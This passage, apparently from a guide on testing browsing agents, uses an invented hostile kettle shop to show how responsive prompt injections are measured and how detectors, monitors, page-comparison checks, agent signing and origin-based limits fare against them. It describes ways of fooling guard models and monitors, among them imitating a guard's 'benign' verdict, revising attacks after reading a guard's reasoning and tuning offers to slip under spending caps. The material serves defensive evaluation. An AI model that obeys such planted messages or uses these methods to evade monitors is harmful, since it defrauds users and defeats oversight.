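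The responsive site stops sending messages once an agent buys the plan, so the recording of a run in which this happens may contain only one message. A new agent that refuses that message during a replay is never asked again. If agents buy the plan in 11 per cent of runs, at most 11 replays in 100 end early for this reason, but these probably cover the tasks on which agents are easiest to fool. The tester can extend a short recording with the remaining messages from the fixed sequence.

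**Steps the recorded agent took by itself.** *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) describes attacks on web services that work through a user's agent. When the researchers had a script repeat only the calls the attacker had asked for, one attack stopped working. The agent had looked up an order and started a return on its own, and the fraudulent refund depended on both steps. Similarly, a message on the kettle shop's payment page may work only on agents that have already typed in an address.

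The tester should still score every replay, including those where the new agent took another path. Dropping them would leave only agents that happened to behave like the recorded ones. The tester should also report the share of replays that diverged, because a high share means the control is working poorly.

Recordings are also weak evidence about live behaviour. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026), detectors separated attacked runs from clean ones almost perfectly on 200 recorded agent runs, but the paper makes no claim about how well they would protect a working agent.

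### What to count

The main measure is attack success per session, the share of valid sessions in which the attacker's goal is met at the end. If the goal is to leak data, a leak at any point in the session counts as success. A single rate doesn't show where attacks failed, so the tester should also count how many sessions reached each stage. The numbers in this table are invented, with 400 sessions in each condition.

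| Stage | What counts in the kettle shop | Fixed sequence | Responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | A message appears in the model's input | 360 | 360 |
| Engaged | The agent clicks on the offer | 60 | 90 |
| Completed | The plan enters the basket | 28 | 50 |
| Undone | The agent removes the plan before paying | 4 | 6 |
| Attack success | The plan is in the final order | 24 | 44 |

A message counts as having reached a session only if it was in the page the harness passed to the model; being in the page the server sent is not enough. The 40 sessions that no message reached provide no evidence about resistance.

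*TRAP* (2026) tests what agents do with tool results left over from earlier tasks, and separates wrong actions that an agent attempts from those that the system accepts. The same distinction matters in the shop, where an agent may press the button for the plan and get an error. Syros and colleagues call an attack partial when the agent starts on it but doesn't finish, either because the model stopped itself or because something in the environment stopped it. A tester should count these two cases separately, since the agent deserves credit only for stopping itself.

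Agents don't always act on a message straight away. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) contains 12,536 synthetic records of agents at work, with every step labelled. In some attacked records, the agent obeys for a step or two and then recovers. In others, it carries on with the user's task and takes the attacker's action later. A simple detector using surface features, such as unfamiliar email addresses, caught 88 per cent of the agents that obeyed to the end, 23.1 per cent of those that delayed and 8.2 per cent of those that recovered. A script that checks only the click after a message would also miss the delayed cases.

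Scoring each stage of an attack separately can show which part improved, if the differences are large enough. When Huang and colleagues removed one adaptive component of ANGLER at a time, engagement stayed between 39.4 and 41.2 per cent, while final success fell from 14.6 per cent to between 10.3 and 12.0 per cent. They conclude that adaptation helps mainly after the agent has engaged. However, repeat runs of the complete attacker varied by about as much as this drop, so chance could explain much of it.

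#### Exposures before success

The tester should also record which message succeeded in each run. The average number of messages before a success is a poor summary because it leaves out the failed runs. In *PsychJail* (2026), a study of persuasion attacks on chat models, the median successful attack took one turn, so most successes came before the attacker had any reply to learn from. If the kettle shop's successes come mostly from its first message, responding to the agent can't have contributed much.

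An agent that checks out after one message hasn't resisted the other two. The tester should therefore divide the successes at each message by the number of agents that received it. Suppose the 44 successes on the responsive site break down like this:

| Message | Agents that received it | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket | 360 | 14 | 3.9% |
| Delivery | 300 | 15 | 5.0% |
| Payment | 150 | 15 | 10.0% |

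An agent that stayed for all three would buy the plan with probability

1 − (1 − 0.039)(1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.10) ≈ 18 per cent

This is well above the 11 per cent per session, but it assumes that agents that left early would have behaved like those that stayed. That is doubtful, because wary agents are probably more likely to leave.

#### The user's task and false alarms

Attack success needs to appear next to success on the user's task, because an agent can avoid buying the care plan by abandoning every purchase. In ANGLER's tests, agents completed 61.9 per cent of tasks on clean sites, 46.4 per cent under randomly chosen attacks and 44.4 per cent under ANGLER's. Most of the drop came from the presence of an attack, and adaptation lowered completion by only two more percentage points.

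The clean condition also measures how often agents do what the attacker wants without being attacked. Rashidi ran every scenario without planted text for this reason. In the kettle shop, an agent might buy a care plan because it seems prudent. If 1 per cent do so on clean pages, the tester can't attribute all of the 11 per cent to the messages.

A false alarm occurs when the agent treats honest content as an attack. Ordinary pages rarely cause one, so the tester needs honest pages that look suspicious, such as one that requires a choice of delivery slot or has a real need to confirm an address. Some errands should also require the care plan, and an agent that refuses to provide it on those errands has failed its user, even if it looks safe in the attack runs.

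### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are constructed. The fixed sequence succeeds in 6 per cent of runs and the responsive site in 11 per cent, a difference of 5 points. If the runs are independent, with n in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 100 tasks per condition, this is

√(0.06 × 0.94/100 + 0.11 × 0.89/100) = √(0.000564 + 0.000979) ≈ 0.039

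The 95 per cent interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 5 ± 7.7 points, which runs from about −3 to +13. The result is compatible with the responsive site doing slightly worse than the fixed sequence or far better.

With 400 tasks per condition, the standard error halves to about 0.0196. The interval is 5 ± 3.9 points, or about +1 to +9. The responsive site now looks better, but the size of its advantage is still very uncertain.

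*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating such agents, recommends calculating a test's power before running it, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect. If the true rates are 6 and 11 per cent, an experiment with 100 tasks per condition has only about a 25 per cent chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. With 400, the chance is about 72 per cent. For 80 per cent, the tester needs

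n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.11 × 0.89) / 0.05² ≈ 484

Testing 400 tasks under each of five conditions requires 2,000 runs. At the speeds seen on ANGLER's sites, these would take 36 to 167 hours if run one at a time.

#### Using the matched tasks

The calculation above ignores the fact that both conditions use the same tasks. Suppose that on 20 of the 400 tasks both versions succeed, on 24 only the responsive site does, and on 4 only the fixed sequence does. This gives the same totals, 44 and 24. With b = 24 and c = 4, the standard error of the difference is now

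√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(28 − 1) / 400 ≈ 0.013

The interval narrows to about +2.5 to +7.5 points. McNemar's test uses only the 28 tasks where the results differ. If responding made no difference, the chance of a split this uneven would be about 0.02 per cent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired comparisons. Pairing helps only if the same tasks tend to succeed in both conditions, so the tester has to publish the results for each task, not just the totals.

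Repeating tasks adds less information than the number of runs suggests. If the responsive site's 400 runs are four runs on each of 100 tasks, and the results of two runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 400 runs give about as much information as 400/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 160 independent runs. The interval around the 11 per cent then widens from 8–14 to 6–16. A simple way to account for this is to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks.

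*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles reworded versions of one question in the same way. It also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. A standard error half its proper size would make the interval for 100 tasks as narrow as the correct interval for 400.

The same paper checks its method by comparing two samples from one model, where the true difference is zero. A tester can do the same by running the fixed sequence twice and analysing the two sets of results as if they came from different conditions. If the analysis regularly shows a difference, something in the set-up is wrong.

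#### When the two sites serve the same pages

An agent that ignores all three messages and keeps moving gets identical pages from the kettle shop's branching plan and from a fixed sequence with the same texts. The pages differ only if it closes a message, goes back or accepts the plan. If this happens in a share s of runs, and the success rate in those runs differs by δ, the overall difference is

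s · δ

With s = 0.2 and δ = 10 points, this is only 2 points. Detecting a rise from 6 to 8 per cent with 80 per cent power would take about 2,500 runs per condition.

It takes less compute to save the session just before the two sites first serve different pages, then continue it from there under both policies. The agent's history is identical up to that point, so any systematic difference afterwards comes from the policies. The harness must be able to restore the agent's memory as well as the shop's state.

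### What to fix and publish

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, lists four things a multi-turn test should report: the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker sees hidden signals, whether the conversation resets between trials, and whether success means one harmful response or a finished task. For a browsing agent, both the agent's actions and the attacker's messages count as turns, so the test should report the limits on both.

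Testers should publish the attacker's model and prompt because both affect the score. But a strong prompt can also help real attackers, and the Google team kept its best ones private. Testers can instead describe the prompt publicly and share the text with other testers on request.

The attacker's view should be a list of the exact fields the policy could read. For *PIPES* (2026), a study of defences for agents, the list would include the target agent's reasoning after each failed attempt.

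Practice runs, in which the attacker improves its messages, have to end before scoring begins. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), which automates the search for weaknesses in agents, freezes what its attacker has learned before the held-out test and then allows one attack per case. The tester should use different tasks for practice and scoring, and report the number of practice runs.

Repeated scored runs show how much an agent varies on one task, but not how much the attacker varies, because another round of practice might produce better or worse messages. Hofer and colleagues' design covers both kinds of variation by using several separately prepared texts and running each one repeatedly.

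The description of the agent needs the same detail: the model and harness versions, what the harness keeps from earlier pages, the action limit and the dates of the runs.

### How a test goes wrong

| Failure | How it shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker is too weak | Near-zero success everywhere, with empty or refused messages | Run the same attacker on an agent known to be vulnerable |
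| A judge model miscounts | The score changes when another judge reads the same runs | Have people label a sample from each condition |
| The attack breaks the site | Users' tasks fail but the attacker gains nothing | Send the scripted shopper through the attacked pages |
| The agent recognises the test | Its reasoning or answer mentions a test | Repeat some tasks in a more realistic shop |
| The attacker practised on the scored tasks | Success drops sharply on new tasks | Keep a set of tasks that the attacker never sees |

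Models that write attacks sometimes refuse. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the attacker, 37 per cent of the texts were empty, and some of the others warned the target that they were malicious. Changing the attacker's instructions and scoring cut the share of texts with such problems from about 47 to 23 per cent. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a small study of attacks over several turns, attacker refusals used up 3 of the 10 turns against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made Gemini look more resistant than it was. A tester should report refused and empty messages separately.

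**Judge models.** A program can inspect the order without a judge model, but softer outcomes, such as whether the agent warned the user, may need one. Precision and recall describe a judge's errors. Precision is the share of its reported successes that are real, and recall is the share of real successes that it reports.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that three general chat models used as judges had precision of 0.81 to 0.94 but recall of only 0.06 to 0.65. A purpose-built classifier had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so the success rate for the same responses varied widely with the judge. Hofer and colleagues' judge missed no successful attack, but only 29.4 per cent of the successes it reported against GPT-5 were real. The judge in AgentDrift also mistook honest requests for attacks, rejecting 1,494 of 1,500 harmless records that looked suspicious.

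Such errors can create a difference between conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the judge's recall, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Suppose the true rate is 6 per cent in both conditions and the judge's recall is 0.9. If the judge wrongly counts 5 per cent of failures in the fixed sequence, the measured rate is 10.1 per cent. If the responsive site's longer, messier sessions raise that error to 10 per cent, its measured rate is 14.8 per cent. The judge has produced a gap of nearly 5 points from nothing.

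The more attempts an attacker makes, the more chances the judge has to be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares automatic judges with 6,642 human labels, reports that a popular attack based on many repeated samples benefited especially from such errors. The paper multiplies each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, which corrects for false successes but not missed ones. This adjustment can considerably change how effective the attacks look.

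**Broken sites and recognised tests.** A message that covers the checkout button lowers the user's success rate just as a message that distracts the agent does. The scripted shopper can't be distracted, so if it also fails, the message has broken the site. It is harder to tell when an agent has recognised a test, since it may never write down its suspicion. An invented shop with three products and no reviews gives an agent good reason to suspect a test.

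Trying out versions of the policy on the scored tasks can inflate the reported success rate. Suppose a tester tries 20 versions on the same 100 tasks and reports the best result. If every version has a true success rate of 6 per cent and their results are independent, the best will score about 11 per cent on average. Selection alone produces this increase, which is as large as the responsive site's entire advantage in the worked example.

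### Reading another team's result

1. Did the team include a site that showed just as many messages without responding? If not, the result may only show that asking more often works.
2. What could the attacker read? If it saw the agent's reasoning or the user's request, the rate is closer to a worst case than to what a site could achieve.
3. In how many sessions did a message reach the model? A low success rate means little if most agents never received the attack.
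4. Did a program check the final state, or did a model judge the transcript? For a judge, look for precision and recall in each condition.
5. How many different tasks were there, as opposed to runs? Even with no successes on 100 independent tasks, the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent.
6. Were the scored tasks new to the attacker, and how many versions of the attack did the team try before choosing one?
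7. Did the same attacker succeed against any agent? If it never did, the test can't distinguish a strong agent from a weak attack.
8. How often did the agent finish the user's task on clean pages, attacked pages and honest pages that look suspicious?
9. Which versions of the model and harness did the team test, and when? A result for last spring's agent may not hold for the one that the company sells today.

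## Testing defences against a website that responds

Many browsing agents have some defence against planted instructions, and a buyer may want to know whether it would work in the kettle shop. The tester can run the same agent with the defence on and off, in both the fixed-sequence shop and the responsive one. In an invented example, the defence cuts attack success from 6 to 1 per cent in the fixed-sequence shop and from 11 to 7 per cent in the responsive one. When the messages are fixed, it stops five in six of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but only four in eleven when the messages depend on what the agent does.

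The attacker policy needs practice runs against the defended agent, because a real shop owner can buy that agent and practise on it. A policy that has only been run against the undefended agent may fail only because nobody adapted it to the defence. Replaying that policy's recorded messages has the same weakness.

### Detectors that judge one page at a time

A page detector is a model that labels each page clean or attacked. Chen and colleagues trained two, together called BrowseSafe-Guard, on their pairs of attacked and clean pages. One reads text and the other reads screenshots. In training, each had to score the attacked page higher than its clean copy, so it couldn't do well just by learning which kinds of site attract attacks. Both are small, and the text detector costs about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, compared with 19 to 181 dollars for using a leading general model.

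| What the detector reads | F1 (out of 100) | False alarms on clean pages | Missed attacks | Honest ten-page visits with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 98.29 | 1.35% | 2.1% | 13% |
| Markdown | 93.26 | 7.40% | 6.2% | 54% |
| Accessibility tree | 92.98 | 5.77% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Screenshot | 93.32 | 6.08% | 7.2% | 47% |

The last two columns are not from the paper. Half of the test pages contained an attack, so the share of missed attacks can be calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rate. The last column assumes that alarms on different pages are independent. They probably cluster on a real site because its pages share a layout. Fewer visits would then have an alarm, but some honest shops would trigger one on almost every visit.

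What a missed attack costs depends on what the harness does after an alarm. Let m be the chance that the detector misses an attacked page, and f the chance that the agent follows a message it receives. If the harness discards flagged pages and carries on, k messages succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − m·f)ᵏ

If the harness ends the visit at the first alarm, the shop can ask again only when the detector missed the earlier message and the agent refused it. For three messages, the probability is

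m·f · (1 + x + x²), where x = m(1 − f)

With m = 0.08 and f = 0.1, a single message succeeds 0.8 per cent of the time. If the site sends three messages, the chance that at least one succeeds is 2.4 per cent if the harness carries on after a detection and 0.9 per cent if it stops. Stopping removes nearly all of the site owner's gain from asking again, but it could cut short almost half of ten-page visits to honest sites. An owner who has tested messages against the detector will choose ones it tends to miss, so m from a benchmark is too low for that owner's pages.

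*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model that reads the user's instruction and the page's HTML and screenshot. The guard runs in parallel with the agent, so it adds no waiting time. On 802 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses copies of real websites, the smaller version of WARD raised a false alarm on 0.26 per cent of steps and lowered the agent's performance by 0.37 per cent. A rival guard flagged 13.12 per cent of steps and lowered performance by 7.88 per cent.

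WARD did much worse on other pages. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 clean, real web pages for each of five kinds of site, including Reddit, GitHub and Google Forms. WARD missed at most 2 per cent of the attacked pages but flagged between 26 and 47 per cent of the clean ones. BrowseSafe, the predecessor of BrowseSafe-Guard, missed 41 to 64 per cent of the attacks. A false-alarm rate evidently depends on the pages as much as on the detector, so a buyer should measure it on the sites the agent will visit.

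An attacker can also target the detector. On attacked pages, Cao and colleagues inserted text that imitated a guard's own "benign" verdict. When the text was in the HTML, the rival guard's detection rate fell from 85.2 to 22.9 per cent. WARD, whose training had included such tricks, still caught every attack. The researchers then let an attacker revise each attack after reading the guard's reasoning. With five attempts, almost no attacks got past WARD, but with ten, between 3 and 6 per cent did. The shop's owner can't see the reasoning of a customer's guard, but the model is public, so the owner can run a copy.

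A general model's ability to detect attacks doesn't show whether it will resist them, so a vendor's detection score can't replace a test of the agent carrying out tasks. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify attacked pages, and separately had them carry out user tasks on the same pages. In 74.15 per cent of the cases where a model followed the planted text, the same model flagged that page in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged about 98 per cent of attacked pages in Markdown form, yet followed the planted text on about a fifth of them. It also flagged 21 per cent of clean pages, so some of its flagging was indiscriminate.

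BrowseSafe-Guard and WARD both judge the current page without the earlier ones, which a responsive site can exploit. Suppose the agent declines the care plan on the basket page, and the delivery page then lists cover among the steps still to complete. Honest shops often include lines like this. Here it is an attack because the agent has already declined, which the delivery page doesn't show. A detector strict enough to flag the line would also flag many honest checkouts.

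The shop's owner may also be able to detect an alarm from the log. If the harness discards a flagged page and the agent requests it again, the owner sees the repeated request and can try different wording. A tester should therefore give the attacker policy a rule for reloads, then count the attacked sessions that had an alarm before the plan was added to the order and the clean sessions that had any alarm.

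### Fetching a page under several identities

If a site shows agents one page and people another, anyone can detect this by requesting both. Zychlinski suggests that security services run crawlers built for this purpose, such as PhishParrot, in which a language model chooses the crawler's network address, user agent and other traits to imitate the visitors that a phishing site targets. A harness could similarly request each page a second time as an ordinary browser and compare the two versions.

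This should expose cloaking that depends only on who is asking, such as SPLX's inflated résumé. It breaks down once the page also depends on what the visitor has done. There are three ways to make the second request for the kettle shop's basket page, and each has a problem:

- A fresh browser has no session, so it gets an empty basket, and the pages differ for an honest reason.
- A browser that carries the agent's session cookie gets the right basket, but the shop now sees one session coming from two browsers and may stop the attack. The extra request may also move the attacker policy to its next message.
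- A program that repeats the whole visit in a second browser will probably click and type like a program. The shop then attacks both visitors, the two pages match, and the check passes.

A fair comparison would require a person to repeat the visit at human speed, which is too slow to do for every page.

Ordinary variation also causes false alarms. Adverts rotate, stock changes, and prices depend on the visitor's country. Some honest publishers serve AI programs a stripped-down version of a page, as Lane found at *Time*. Fetching the page twice under the same identity shows how much it normally varies, and only a larger difference between identities should raise an alarm.

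Hostile sites are so rare that even a low false-positive rate is a problem. Khodayari and colleagues found planted text on about one host in 87,000. If cloaked attacks were equally rare and the comparison wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest hosts, it would flag about 870 honest hosts for each hostile one.

A test of this defence needs four versions of the shop: one that serves everyone the same pages, one that personalises honestly, one that cloaks at the first request, and one that adds its first message after the kettle is in the basket. If the comparison detects the third version but not the fourth, it works against cloaking but offers little protection against a site that responds to the agent's actions.

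Zychlinski also suggests decoy agents, which browse like real agents and raise an alarm when a site tries to extract data from them. These suit the fourth shop better because their behaviour triggers the attack. But a decoy finds only the messages that its own behaviour triggers, so the operator needs some decoys that accept small requests and some that refuse them.

### Hiding the agent or declaring it

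A shop can't single out an agent it doesn't recognise. Zychlinski recommends that agents vary their user agent, screen size and other browser properties from visit to visit. This helps against a site that classifies visitors at the first request, but a responsive site can wait until the visitor has typed and clicked. A test of a disguise should last a whole visit and record, at every request, the site's estimate of whether the visitor is an agent. It should also let the site retrain its classifier, since Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier recovered most of its accuracy when retrained.

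The opposite approach is for the agent to prove what it is. In August 2025, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, introduced a category called signed agents. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that the remote browser running such an agent adds a cryptographic signature to each request, and Cloudflare checks the signature. Cloudflare planned to let its large customers set one rule for all signed agents. The first group was ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and the browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare lists them in a public directory.

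Signing helps honest shops, which want some automated visitors and not others. A signature lets a shop admit an agent that is buying a kettle and block a program that is testing stolen cards, without guessing which is which from screen sizes. It also stops other programs from posing as a known agent. But signing is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues point out in *FP-Agent* that it can't detect agents that don't identify themselves.

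The case against is the one that Franklin and colleagues raised, that a hostile shop can use the declaration too. Its owner doesn't even need to verify the signature, because hardly anyone would forge a signature in order to be attacked. In the terms of the r · a formula, signing raises r, the chance that the shop recognises the agent, to 1. The attack's success rate on that shop then rises from r · a to a, an increase of

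(1 − r) · a

Suppose a shop recognises the agent one time in five without signing and every time with it. If half of the attacks on a recognised agent succeed, signing raises the success rate from 10 to 50 per cent. If only 1 per cent succeed, signing raises it from 0.2 to 1 per cent. If one visit in 1,000 is to a hostile shop, signing leads to 400 extra successful attacks per million visits in the first case and 8 in the second.

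The risk added by signing therefore increases with how easily the agent is fooled, so its maker should measure *a* before deciding whether to sign. The benefit depends on how many honest sites turn away unsigned agents. A tester can estimate both by running the agent signed and unsigned in two shops: a responsive one that reads signatures and otherwise has to guess who is visiting, and an honest one with an ordinary bot filter. An agent could also sign only on sites where the user already has an account, so that unfamiliar shops would still have to guess.

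### Monitoring the whole session

A session monitor reads the agent's steps in order and checks whether they still serve the user. In the kettle shop, it would detect a sequence that no single page contains, in which three pages in a row pushed the same product, the agent declined twice, and the product then appeared in the order without any instruction from the user.

Testers can score such monitors on AgentDrift, the collection of synthetic agent runs. Pinjari and Saint-Germain label each of its 71,024 steps as benign, hijacked, the point where an injection enters, or an injection that the agent resisted. A tester can therefore check whether a monitor found the right step as well as whether it raised an alarm. An operator who knows the right step can tell which actions to undo and which source to distrust.

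The simple detector that missed most of the delayed and partial hijacks used six features of each run, such as its length and whether any message went to someone outside the user's contacts, but none recorded the order of events. It caught 55.4 per cent of attacks overall. It also flagged 18.7 per cent of the runs in which the agent had resisted an attack, compared with 10.5 per cent of ordinary runs, so it was partly detecting attempts, whether or not they succeeded. About one attacked run in five had no outside recipient, no outside web address and no suspicious keyword. A monitor can catch these only by comparing what the agent did with what the user asked for.

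Pinjari and Saint-Germain conclude that nearly half of the attacks require a model of the sequence to detect. That is plausible, but the failure of six crude features doesn't establish it, since better features might work without using the order of the steps. A direct check would give the same monitor each run twice, once with the steps in order and once shuffled.

More basically, the collection is a poor guide to responsive sites because its labelling rules allow at most one injection per run, which the agent either follows or resists. It therefore can't include a run in which the agent refuses a message on the product page and then follows one at the basket, which is the outcome a responsive site's owner hopes for. A monitor trained on these runs might treat the danger as over once the agent has refused an injection.

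The synthetic runs also contain shortcuts. One invented domain, ext-audit.com, appears in 28.9 per cent of the planted texts. In four of the five settings, the names of the user and their contacts largely reveal whether the run contains an attack. A lookup table of only these names classified 86.1 per cent of the test runs correctly, compared with 55.8 per cent for always answering "no attack". Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend replacing names with placeholders, and a buyer should ask whether a vendor has done this.

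Running the monitor on complete sessions from the responsive shop avoids both problems. An alarm counts as a defence only if it comes before the payment, so the tester should score later alarms separately. The test should also include the errands that require a care plan, since a monitor that stops those purchases has learned to flag care plans in general. A monitor that reads page text can also receive planted instructions, so some of the shop's messages should target it directly, as Cao and colleagues' messages did with guards.

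### Limits that hold whatever the page says

Every defence so far depends on recognising something: an attack, a cloaked page or a change in behaviour. Another approach restricts what the agent can do even after it has been fooled. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang and colleagues extend to agents the browser rule that keeps one site's scripts away from another site's data. Their system, SOPGuard, works inside the open-source browser BrowserOS:

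1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the text with the page's origin, meaning its protocol, host name and port.
2. When the agent produces something new, such as a summary, the model identifies which labelled items it drew on, and the new text inherits their labels.
3. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
4. If they differ, SOPGuard pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the action.

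In the researchers' tests, ChatGPT Atlas had private data from an earlier site in its history when it visited a Google Form whose owner had planted instructions. It typed the data into the form in 29 of 30 runs. SOPGuard reduced the rate of such leaks in BrowserOS from high levels to zero throughout the benchmark, and added 2.07 to 5.79 per cent to running time. Success on ordinary tasks didn't change significantly, although five runs per comparison may be too few to detect a small loss.

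The researchers don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so the result of zero violations shows that the warning appeared when it should have but leaves open how often people would click "Approve". A responsive site can make approval more likely by waiting until the checkout to ask for a phone number from the user's email, when the request looks like part of the purchase. A realistic test therefore needs people to answer the warnings. A scripted user who always approves and one who always denies give the two extremes.

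The second step depends on the model's judgement, so a page can try to mislead the model about where the text came from. Wang and colleagues tried this, and even an automated search that used many more attempts raised the violation rate only slightly. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 assigned labels accurately, but the smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less reliable. Data that the user typed into the request carries no origin label, so a site can ask for it without triggering a warning. A tester can check this by putting one canary string in the user's mailbox and another in the request.

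SOPGuard separates sites from each other, while *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) separates the parts of a single page, so that a product review can't lead the agent to change the user's password. For each button or field, a model decides whether the user's task needs it, reading only the task and the parts of the page's code that enclose that button or field. A second process works down from the top of the page and labels regions as the site's own, users' posts, sellers' listings or outside content such as adverts. A region can never have more trust than the one that contains it. Ordinary software then removes what the task doesn't need and blocks clicks on the rest.

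On WebArena tasks with three kinds of planted pop-up, Prismata cut the average attack success rate from 85.5 to 0.7 per cent. Under attack, the agent, which ran on GPT-5.4-mini, completed 23.0 per cent of its tasks with the defence and 4.5 per cent without it. On clean pages, the defence lowered completion from 29.9 to 26.6 per cent, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. In a sample of 20 tasks, model fees rose from about 1.11 to 1.62 dollars with caching. The total time spent on model requests grew about two and a half times, although many of the requests run at once.

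Prismata's design relies on an honest site owner. Villa and Tan examined 90,408 places where outside content appeared on 5,664 real pages. Only 1.2 per cent of these contained anything an agent could click or fill in, and all but 94 of those came after a clue, such as a "Reviews" heading, that outside content was about to begin. In the kettle shop, the attacker writes the headings, the code around each button and the button itself. Villa and Tan place hostile owners outside their threat model, so the kettle shop would test Prismata against an attack it isn't designed to stop.

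A fair test with a responsive website would put the attacker in an advert on an otherwise honest shop, confined to its own frame but able to change its text each time the agent acts. Prismata should cope with these changes because it filters the page again before every step. If the advert changed after the agent read the page but before it clicked, validation before execution would still be needed.

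### What remains possible inside one site

When the agent types the user's address into the kettle shop's delivery form, it does what the user wanted, so rules about origins or permissions don't block it. The shop can exploit this by listing the kettle at 32 pounds and charging 38, or by claiming that the cheaper kettle is out of stock. It can also ask for the user's date of birth in the delivery form, or have the button that confirms the address also start a subscription. Villa and Tan treat fake reviews that steer a purchase in the same way. An agent that has to read reviews to do its job must be free to believe them, and Villa and Tan leave that problem to the model's judgement and the platform's moderators.

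A spending cap on the card and user confirmation before any payment still help because they apply outside the page. The 32-pound kettle with the 55-pound plan costs 87 pounds, so a card capped at 40 pounds would decline the payment whatever the agent's reasoning.

A responsive site can adapt its attack to a spending cap. If the agent sets the price filter to a maximum of 40 pounds and chooses a kettle for 32, the site can tell from its log that 8 pounds are left and offer a care plan for 7. A fixed test suite with a 55-pound plan would miss this weakness, because the cap would stop every attack. To find it, the tester has to let the attacker policy set the plan's price, and the verifier has to check the order for the plan, not only the total.

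How well confirmation protects the user depends on who writes the summary they see. If the agent writes it, the shop's message can influence it, and the user may read that the order includes "required delivery cover". A summary from the payment service shows the true amount, but perhaps not the separate items. A tester can run the same attacked sessions with each kind of summary and count how many people approve the purchase. Someone who approves 39 pounds for a kettle and cover has still bought the cover, so the verifier should record the attack as successful.
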